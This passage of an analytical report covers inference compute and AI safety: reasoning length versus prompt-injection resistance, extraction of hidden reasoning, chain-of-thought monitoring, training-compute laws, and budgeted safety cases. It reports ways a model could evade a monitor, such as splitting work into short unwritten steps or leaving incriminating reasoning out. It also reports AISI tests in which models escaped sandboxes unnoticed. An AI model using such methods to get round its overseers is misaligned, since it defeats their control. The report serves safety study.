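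These figures are based only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work had assumed attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When they checked the reasoning for secrets, harmful content and signs that the model was following the hidden instructions, longer budgets made the results worse. Resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% in one model, R1-Qwen-14B.

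They explain this with the formula for repeated attempts, treating each extra token as another chance to reveal something forbidden. If that chance is one in 10,000 per token, the total chance is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The formula probably overstates the risk for a model that has settled on a safe course early in its reasoning, since later tokens may then add almost no risk.

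How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A leaked password does harm wherever it appears, but an injected instruction usually does harm only if the model acts on it, so Wu and colleagues consider the decline for prompt injection less worrying in practice. The decline becomes more serious when a model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of that setting, Phi-4-reason resisted every attack with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of attacks with 8,000.

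Hiding the reasoning helps, but attackers can sometimes extract it. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That is a success rate of more than one in 800, so a claim that the reasoning stays hidden needs its own limit on attempts.

### Monitors and agents with different budgets

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a weak monitor oversaw a stronger agent better when it had more inference compute, and that the extra compute helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. A developer can therefore make up for some of a monitor's weakness by giving it more inference compute.

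METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) provides evidence that the comparison itself matters. METR gave agents a main task and a side task to complete without the monitor noticing. Models with longer time horizons were better both as agents and as monitors. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent succeeded.

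Time horizons depend on the token budget, which complicates any safety argument based on that ratio. AISI's frontier time horizon for cyber tasks was about seven times as long with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million. If a developer used the same model as both agent and monitor, but gave the agent the larger budget and the monitor the smaller one, the agent's time horizon on these tasks would be about seven times the monitor's. Watching for sabotage is a different task from hacking, so the real advantage could be larger or smaller. But using an equally capable model as the monitor doesn't guarantee the ratio if the developer cuts the monitor's budget to save money.

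A monitor's access to the agent's reasoning can matter more than the compute budget of either. This access raised the monitor's catch rate by more than 50 percentage points when the agent was GPT-5, but by much less when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests that the effect may be smaller for Claude because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors caught it very often even without the summaries.

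### What a model can do without writing

The case for relying on written reasoning is that hard tasks force a model to write. A standard language model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can do only a limited number of steps that each depend on the previous one before it has to write something down and read it back. If each layer handles one step, a model with 100 layers needs at least 100 tokens of intermediate text for a task with 10,000 dependent steps. A monitor that reads this text may be able to spot a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

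This argument assumes a limit on how much computation a model can do without writing it out, but not on the model's total budget. A larger token budget lets the model write more, but it also gives the monitor more to read, so the argument can still hold when the budget grows too large for an inability argument to hold. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, which gives the argument some support. OpenAI's researchers also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more total compute.

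The layers limit only how much a model can do between tokens. They don't ensure that the text is honest or that a monitor can understand it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore called the opportunity to monitor reasoning both new and fragile. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitorability into five conditions that must all hold, and proposes an indicator to track each.

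By late 2026, models could do much more work without writing it out. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and the tests didn't measure planning. But a safety argument that assumed the old limit would now understate it by a factor of more than six.

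In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning. Some architectural changes had the same effect. They call their measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The limit on what models can do without written reasoning therefore tends to rise through ordinary progress, even if no one is trying to hide anything.

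One such change is to run the same layers several times before producing each token. Running 100 layers eight times allows up to 800 dependent steps between tokens, so the 10,000-step task needs only about 13 tokens of text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that GPT-6 Astra has this looped design. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two smaller models and found that the amount of written text stayed fairly stable on most tasks. Developers therefore can't rely on a drop in written text to show that a model is doing more unwritten work.

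A model might also write its reasoning down but leave out the incriminating parts. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were poor at controlling what their reasoning contained, and got worse at it with more post-training and longer thinking. AISI's December tests found recent models better at leaving out specified content on request, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The monitor therefore has an advantage on longer tasks. The evidence on training is less consistent, because Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

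Average scores don't show whether a reasoning monitor would catch a catastrophic plan, because a model may leave out its reasons for a trivial answer and still be unable to plan a catastrophe without writing the plan down. A developer therefore has to compare the difficulty of the specific harm with the limit on what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. A 20-hour operation, for example, is far beyond a 40-minute limit.

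But a model could split a long operation into parts, each short enough to work out without writing, and record only harmless-looking notes between them. With a 6-minute limit, 20 hours of work takes 200 parts. If the monitor has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong in each part, it will almost certainly catch the operation. With a 40-minute limit, the monitor has the same 5% chance per part but only 30 parts to check, so its chance of catching the operation falls to 79%.

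AISI's sandbox tests are consistent with this argument. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网科技 reports that the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. A developer with stronger isolation therefore has better grounds to rely on the monitor.

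*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI report behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A developer whose safety argument depends on visible reasoning should therefore remeasure the limit on unwritten reasoning for every new model, even if the token budget and the monitor stay the same.

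## Training-compute thresholds and company safety policies

Legislators need a way to decide which AI models deserve close scrutiny before anyone has tested them. Several laws use the amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so these laws place lighter duties on developers of models below a set amount.

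A training-compute threshold works as a safety argument only if models below it stay less dangerous than models above it, however much inference compute people use to run them. The laws don't state that premise.

### Legal thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets its training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and place it in a class with extra duties. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As example reasons for an amendment, the article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but not inference compute.

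The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But the threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update. An update prompted by the number of models passing the threshold would presumably raise it, which would exempt more models while inference compute is making them more capable.

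The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the bill doesn't list inference after release. Legislators foresaw that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" one day and might require another law. The National Law Review notes that a state department must review the definitions every year.

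The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for Illinois, with audits a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions as nearly identical. A draft federal bill closely tracked them in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

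| Rule | Training compute (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | In force |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly identical definition to California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, for reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |

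### Ord's exchange rate

The philosopher Toby Ord argued early in the era of reasoning models that inference compute could break this approach. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, started from earlier research on how the two kinds of compute substitute for each other. That research suggested that ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as raising training compute by between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten. Ord took a value within that range as a rule of thumb:

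effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute.

Since 10^0.7 is about 5, ten times the inference is worth about five times the training.

Ord's main example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. That is an increase of four orders of magnitude, which the rule treats as 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of extra training compute. The model should therefore perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Either figure is above the EU and California thresholds, although the model's actual training compute is below both.

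Matching a model trained at the thresholds themselves would take much less inference. By the same rule, this model would need about 27 times the usual inference to match one trained with 10^25 FLOP, and about 720 times to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

Whether anyone can afford such multiples depends on the usual cost. An answer from ChatGPT without reasoning cost less than a cent, according to *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026). Ten thousand times that is under $100, but for an agent run that already costs $10, the same multiple comes to $100,000.

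Ord expects the largest gains on tasks that are long or easy to check. A user could therefore use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference compute on a few important tasks and the normal amount on the rest, which isn't possible with training compute.

He also points out that a shift towards inference reduces some risks. If every task needs 100 times the inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks on the day a model is ready. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open model still has to pay to run it. These constraints limit how widely people could use a dangerous capability, but they offer less protection against an attacker who needs it only once.

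### Ruiloba Portilla's reply

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from August 2026, is the most direct test of Ord's argument. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require oversight of those above 10^22, so MIRI has a strong interest in whether inference compute makes such limits ineffective. Ruiloba Portilla collected public benchmark results and grouped them by training compute and by tokens used.

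He found that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. This is close to Ord's exchange rate, since his figure of 0.7 implies 1/0.7, or 1.43.

However, the worked example behind the 1.4 gives 1.16. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. For a gap of 1.4 orders, the models trained with less compute would have needed about 2.8 million tokens. If the token figures are right, inference was a better substitute for training than Ruiloba Portilla states, and the equivalent of Ord's 0.7 is 0.86.

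I would not put much weight on either decimal.

Ruiloba Portilla sorted models into training-compute bands half an order of magnitude wide, so models in two bands whose lower edges are a factor of ten apart can differ in training compute by a factor of about 3 to 32. He also counted tokens, and smaller models use less compute per token. If the smaller model has a third as many active parameters, 14.4 times the tokens takes only about five times the compute.

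His main objection to Ord is that the gains from inference run out. In every release period he examined, scores stopped improving past some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. If that pattern holds, a model's training compute limits the score it can reach, however much inference it uses. He concludes that Ord's worry about a 10^24 model performing like a 10^27 one is weaker than it looked, though he thinks thresholds should still allow for some gain from inference.

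He also compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Larger models generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that extra inference closes the gap between smaller and larger models least on difficult work.

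### Why the plateau matters more than the rate

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla nearly agree on the rate but disagree about how far inference can be increased before the rate stops applying. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the table shows the training compute it would match at different rates and different points where extra inference stops helping.

| Inference stops helping at | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 0.7 (Ord) | Rate of 0.86 (GPQA figures) |
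|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the usual amount | 10^24.5 | 10^24.7 | 10^24.9 |
| 100 times | 10^25.0 | 10^25.4 | 10^25.7 |
| 1,000 times | 10^25.5 | 10^26.1 | 10^26.6 |
| 10,000 times | 10^26.0 | 10^26.8 | 10^27.5 |

The model stays below the EU threshold at all three rates if the plateau is at ten times the usual inference, but it reaches the California threshold even at the lowest rate if the plateau is at 10,000 times. METR (2026) makes the same point about any score measured at a fixed spending level.

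Ord accepts that many techniques plateau, and that a model of GPT-4's generation might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he argues that companies are quickly raising the amount of compute at which techniques plateau, and cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a set of abstract puzzles and was still improving. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because o3 and o1-mini are different models and some of the improvement came from training.

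Brown's slides describe a plateau that depended on the method. Minerva, an early mathematics model, went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a benchmark when researchers sampled many answers and chose the most common one, but the gain flattened before 100 samples. Since then, OpenAI's systems have gone from working for seconds to working for hours, and scaffolds now keep them working for days or weeks. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens models could use before their performance levelled off generally grew over time.

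His own evidence for plateaus has some weaknesses. Most of it compares different models, so a dip at high token counts may only mean that the models that write the most aren't the best ones. It doesn't show that a particular model would stop improving. Scores on a test such as GPQA must also flatten as they approach 100%.

Ruiloba Portilla's token budgets were also small. His data give the output tokens for a whole benchmark run, so 1.6 million tokens on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is about 8,000 per question. AISI found that scores on cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens per task. Ruiloba Portilla says that his benchmarks lean towards science and checkable answers, and that he didn't study repeated sampling with filtering, which an attacker with a working test for success would probably use.

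The relevant plateau is therefore the one that models just below the threshold reach on dangerous tasks with the best available scaffold. Developers of those models have the least legal obligation to measure it. A scaffold published a year after a model's release could also move its plateau without changing its training compute.

### Inference compute spent on training

Developers can also use extra inference to improve the model itself. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. Two copies of a model played 25,000 games against each other, using a search that looked many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the model play better without searching, and repeated the process.

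A language-model developer could do something similar by giving a model a huge budget for checkable problems, keeping the correct solutions and training the next model on them. A task that used to take a thousand attempts might then take one. A budget bound measured on the old model could not be used for the new one, even if both nominally had the same training compute.

The legal count may miss some of this work. California's list includes reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers during training, but doesn't mention data that a separate model generated beforehand. A recital to the EU's AI Act includes such synthetic data, but generating it can take relatively little compute. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs roughly 74 billion operations per token, so generating a trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold.

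Ruiloba Portilla considers this a more serious challenge to thresholds than extra inference after release. Developers have been making models smaller relative to their training data, which makes inference cheaper. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls about 73-fold per year, but that estimate is fragile, since weighting the data differently gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying group. He also can't observe whether any company runs the full loop.

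### "The Inference Gap"

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, agrees with Ord and argues that rules should cover both a model's weights and its inference settings, because together they determine what the model can do. The paper cites DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, as an existing case. Its developers trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

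By Ord's rule, R1 would need only about 4.5 times the usual inference to perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. But R1's success doesn't show how much inference helped, because its developers also trained it to reason, and better training methods can make a model more capable for the same compute. Still, R1 shows that a model below the threshold can match a leading model of its time, so the threshold alone is a poor test of danger.

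Caparelli Piochi also criticises safety tests run at fixed inference budgets. He would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they offer, declare that budget, and log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. He thinks regulators could add these duties to existing technical guidance without waiting for a research breakthrough.

The proposal works best where the developer runs the servers. For open models, Caparelli Piochi suggests disclosure in the model's documentation, since nobody can cap how much compute a downloader uses. A test at the largest compute budget per call would also not cover a customer who makes thousands of calls, although he recognises elsewhere that agents make calls in such numbers.

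He is less convincing when he warns that agents can use far more compute for inference than was used to train the model. That can be true over a model's whole deployment, but it is very unlikely for a single task. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so it would have to process about 47 trillion tokens during inference to match its training compute. A run of 50 million tokens uses about a millionth of that compute.

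The most obvious fix, adding inference compute to the training total, fails because of the same arithmetic. A 50-million-token run would barely change the total, yet it can determine whether a model completes an attack. A combined threshold would have to weight the two kinds of compute by their effect. Ord also objects that such a threshold would depend on how someone uses a model, whereas the current ones identify dangerous models in advance.

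### Brown's case for testing at higher budgets

Brown criticizes company safety policies more than the law. He says tests for catastrophic risks typically cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference, 100,000 times as much. At Ord's rate, that increase would be equivalent to increasing training compute by 3.5 orders of magnitude, if there were no plateau.

Brown wants companies to measure performance at several budgets and project it to higher ones. He doesn't expect them to spend $10 million on every test. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at ICML 2026, he also proposed updating companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. The projection is difficult because it would span five orders of magnitude. Brown acknowledges a related problem, which is that the only sure way to learn how a model behaves after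 a month is to run it for a month.

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on a puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize, while a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% at 100 times the cost, a gain of seven points per tenfold increase in spending. Puzzles aren't dangerous, and a 14-point gain may be poor value for most customers, but a safety test of only the cheaper setting would leave the costlier one unmeasured.

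Brown also sees a benefit in expensive tests. Capabilities that cost $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so a large test now gives early warning of what many people will soon be able to afford. That would be a 10,000-fold fall in one year. At Ruiloba Portilla's annual rate of 73-fold, the cost would be about $13,700 after one year and $190 after two, so the warning would still be useful and would come somewhat further in advance.

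### What the policies require

Companies have a duty to test a model with the budget a realistic attacker would have, and a separate duty to report the budget they used. If a company tests at $50 per task and publishes that figure, the test is weak, but readers can see its limits. Testing at $10,000 per task produces better evidence, but outsiders can't assess it if the company publishes nothing.

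The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring realistic budgets. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories agree to elicit a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, such as adapting test-time compute. Elicitation must match what realistic misusers could do, and evaluators must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The Code sets no minimum in tokens, attempts or money.

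The Code asks signatories to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model. A full answer would include the budget, but a company could arguably describe its prompts and tools without giving a token limit.

Company frameworks have taken a similar approach. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to approximating the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract, using the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds. Taken literally, this covers an attacker with an inference budget of any size. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relies on suitable scaffolds and the alert thresholds described earlier. Neither document specifies a number of attempts or a spending level for tests.

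Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full reassessment of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. Effective compute meant training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a larger inference budget for the same weights would not have met that condition. The policy also required reassessment after six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation, which could have caught new ways of using inference. Testers had to have enough resources to draw conclusions about realistic attackers.

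Judging whether a model meets the cost limit in Anthropic's 2026 threshold for automated AI research requires knowing what the tests cost to run.

American state laws rely heavily on these company documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. California's bill requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. The bill does not separately require the developer to state the inference budget. Developers may also redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full version for five years.

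Under the New York State Senate's text, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer that promises tests at $10,000 per task but stops at $1,000 has broken the law, whereas a regulator would struggle to prove a breach if the developer had promised only thorough elicitation.

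Both states also require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and leave developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as one. A developer that gives customers 100 times as much inference without changing the weights could therefore argue that it has not modified the model.

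## Writing the budget into a safety case and monitoring it

A developer can avoid this kind of vagueness by writing the budget into the claim. Consider an inability claim of the usual sort: the model cannot help a person without security training to break into an industrial network. No test could establish that, because the claim covers every budget and never expires. With numbers chosen only for illustration, a testable version might read:

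> Until 1 May 2027, a person without security training who spends up to $1,000 attacking one small industrial network with this model has at most a 5% chance of breaking in. This bound covers up to 300 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, made with the tested scaffold or a public one of similar quality. It assumes the attacker sees how the network responds but has no expert help.

The attacker and the $1,000 come from the cyber template. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average in March 2026, so $1,000 would buy 100 of them. The claim covers 300 runs to allow for falling prices, and assumes that the developer released the model at the start of December 2026.

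The claim states the budget in tokens and attempts as well as dollars because prices differ so much between models. At Anthropic's list prices for Mythos 5.2, a run of 50 million tokens, 95% of them input, would cost $480, so $1,000 would buy only two runs.

To support the 5% figure with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 60 different test networks with no break-in on any of them, by the rule of three (3/60 = 5%). Making all 18,000 attempts on a single network would show only that this one network was hard to break into.

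| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A person without security training | Records of who attacks such networks, and with what skills | A skilled person builds a tool and sells it to unskilled ones |
| $1,000 per network | Estimates of what such attackers earn and spend | A break-in pays so well that attackers spend more |
| 50 million tokens per attempt | A capability curve that is flat by 50 million, or an enforced cap | One much longer run succeeds |
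| 300 attempts | 300 failures on each of about 60 networks | Real attackers learn from earlier attempts, but the test runs started afresh |
| Scaffold | Tests of several scaffolds at the full budget | Someone publishes a better one |
| Feedback | Test networks that respond as real ones do | Real networks reveal more |
| Expiry date | The model's price history and a forecast | The provider cuts prices sooner |

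The token limit is probably the weakest part. An attacker with $1,000 could spend it all on one run of five billion tokens, and AISI reports that the latest models scored higher on its cyber tasks with budgets above 100 million tokens. The developer can either cap the length of runs on its own servers, which turns this part into a control argument, or include some far longer runs in the test.

Evaluators should also tell the model its budget. METR (2026) points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. It suggests telling agents their budget and how evaluators will score them, though nobody knows how much difference this makes.

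### Choosing the budget bound

A developer can base the bound on how much money the attacker has, the point where the capability curve plateaus, or the point where each success costs least.

The argument for stating the budget in money is that the safety claim is about a particular attacker. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that the absolute limit of a model's capabilities is becoming too hard to find. Developers therefore increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get from the model in a given time.

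Attackers don't all pay the same price per attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* notes that a sophisticated group with its own tools may pay less than the evaluators did, while an amateur who can't rebuild the test setup may pay more. Someone using a stolen account pays nothing. For a state attacking one well-defended system, the risk of detection may limit the number of attempts long before money does.

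A plateau doesn't depend on prices or on guesses about criminals' finances, but there may not be one. METR notes that the score at the plateau is undefined if the curve never flattens. All ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the cap.

A plateau can also disappear when the conditions change. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 stopped improving on Humanity's Last Exam before five million tokens when it wasn't told whether its answers were right, but was still improving at the cap when it was. A developer who measures the plateau without feedback could therefore set the bound too low for an attacker who can check each attempt.

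The third approach uses the cost per success introduced earlier. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. On a challenge involving a misused encryption scheme, each run cost $3.81 and the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, so a success cost $224 on average. On a harder challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, each run cost $40.18 and the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs, or $965 per success. The attacker in the example could afford either challenge despite the low success rates.

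The cap also affects the cost per success on the harder challenge. Successful runs cost only $7.15 on average because they stopped when they reached the goal, while failed runs continued to the 1,000-step limit. If every success came within the first $10, stopping all runs there would cut the cost per success from $965 to at most $240.

However, the cap with the lowest cost per success is a poor upper limit for a safety claim, because it suits typical tasks and may cut off every run on the hardest ones. Cost per success is also undefined when no run succeeds, which is the usual situation in an inability argument.

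For unsolved tasks, Irregular asks evaluators to report what they spent, since giving up after $2 is very different from giving up after $10,000. If many equally priced runs all fail, the 95% limit used earlier implies that the cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. So $10,000 without a success puts it above about $3,300, but 50 failures at $40 each put it above only about $670. Irregular treats a complete lack of successes as a likely capability threshold. That is too generous for the $2,000 test, because the attacker in the example has more than $670.

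The bound is best based on how much money the attacker has, because that relates the claim to someone who might do the harm. The capability curve then shows how much it would matter if the estimate of that money were wrong, and the cost per success shows how an attacker would best divide the money into runs.

### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on the related question of how large a budget must be before a failed test reveals much about the model. It plans to set "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point where extra tokens no longer extend what a model can do.

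Suppose a model can solve 36 of 71 tasks with 25 million tokens, 44 with 50 million, and still 44 with 100 million. The minimum informative budget would be about 50 million tokens. Failure at 10 million would be weak evidence that the model can't do a task, because it might have succeeded with more tokens.

Evaluators can make a first guess at the token budget from the length of the task. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with the time a skilled human would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times the tokens. The Last Ones, which would take a human expert 20 hours, took at least 30 million tokens. By this rule, a 200-hour operation would need at least 150 to 300 million, and a test capped at 50 million couldn't show whether a model was capable of it.

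Reach can be misleading for safety purposes. It leaves out tasks that a model solves only once, even though an attacker may need only one success. Reach also stops rising when a benchmark runs out of tasks that are slightly too hard for the model.

A budget can be large enough to measure the model and still be far smaller than an attacker's. If 50 million tokens cost $10, an attacker with $1,000 can pay for 99 more runs after the first one fails. Evaluators should treat the minimum informative budget as a floor for each run, but base the budget bound on what an attacker could spend.

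### Extrapolating to larger budgets

No developer can test every budget that matters, so a safety case may have to include a forecast for the untested ones. AISI's illustrative model, for example, succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million.

If its success rate keeps rising by about 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of the token budget, it will reach 48% at 500 million tokens.

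Other curves pass through the same two points and give very different answers.

| What happens above 50 million tokens | Success rate at 500 million |
|---|---|
| The curve is flat | 30% |
| It keeps rising to 100 million, then flattens | 35% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as before | 39% |
| Each doubling adds as much as before | 48% |
| The whole curve is S-shaped (logistic) | 66% |

The S-shaped curve assumes that each doubling multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, here about 1.57. It is plausible because success rates have to start near zero and end near 100%, and such a curve is steepest in the middle. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assume a similar shape in *The Price of Progress* when they relate benchmark scores to cost. A power law, under which each doubling multiplies the success rate itself by a fixed factor, would give an impossible success rate of 108%.

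Real curves can be steeper or flatter than AISI's example. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well agents write training tasks for other models. One agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes instead of 45, a gain of 18 points per doubling. At that rate, AISI's hypothetical model would reach 89% at 500 million tokens.

By contrast, *When Agents Slow Down* ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens, and the gains from each tenfold increase in tokens eventually shrank. But on a packing puzzle, splitting the same 100 million tokens into three sessions produced solutions that would beat those from a single long session about 82% of the time. A forecast based on the shrinking gains in long runs would miss this improvement.

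Even if the developer knows the straight line is right, the measured points are uncertain. Suppose each of AISI's two figures came from a separate set of 100 runs. The 95% interval would be about 21% to 39% at 50 million tokens, 32% to 64% at 500 million, and 43% to 89% at five billion. The interval widens because an error in the slope adds to the forecast's error with every doubling of the token budget. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows the same effect in forecasts of how training compute reduces a model's prediction errors.

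A developer should report both kinds of uncertainty. For this model, the developer would forecast a 48% success rate at 500 million tokens, with a sampling range of 32% to 64% if the straight line holds. The developer would add that other plausible curves give 30% to 66%, and that nobody has tested the model above 50 million tokens. If the highest acceptable success rate were 50%, the straight-line forecast would be just below it, but the evidence wouldn't justify claiming that the model's actual rate stays below 50%.

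Several long runs would narrow the range far more than a better formula would. When the developer has many short attempts at the same requests, the Beta-Bernoulli forecast can help instead.

AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. In tests with software agents, a method that read only the first 20 steps chose among eight unfinished attempts better than methods that read the complete ones, while using about 85% fewer tokens. This worked because the agents seldom abandoned a wrong first idea. However, the method only predicts which run is most promising. It doesn't predict how many failing runs would recover with ten times the budget, and a safety forecast must account for those late recoveries.

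### Cerruti's proposal

In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (2026), Tommaso Cerruti proposes making such forecasts a regular part of safety testing. Cerruti argues that a model can look safe in a limited test and become unsafe when an attacker spends more. Attackers can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and put more compute into the most promising attempts. They have reason to keep paying as long as the expected reward exceeds the cost. Cerruti therefore wants developers to assess risk at several levels of attacker effort and state the conditions under which each safety claim holds.

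The labels are clearly worthwhile, and a developer could add them now with almost no work. Linking effort to reward also helps developers estimate how much an attacker would spend on each target. If a break-in is worth $50,000 and a further $1,000 of attempts has a 5% chance of success, those attempts are worth $2,500 to the attacker on average. The $1,000 limit in the example would then need much better evidence.

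The projections are harder to defend. An attacker who adapts is likely to do better than a curve from repeated, identical runs predicts, and the range of forecasts is already wide at ten times the tested budget. Goemans, Altman and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for extra inference, where researchers have found regular patterns, and less so for new scaffolds. But they say it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on forecasts.

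A projection works best as a warning. If the upper end of its range crosses the danger level, the developer should test further or add safeguards. If the whole range stays below that level, the projection modestly supports the claim, but only for budgets close to those tested.

### How falling prices age a claim

In the example, $1,000 buys 100 attempts when the model is released. If token prices fell tenfold, the same sum would buy 1,000, and the attacker could make 700 attempts that the claim doesn't cover, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

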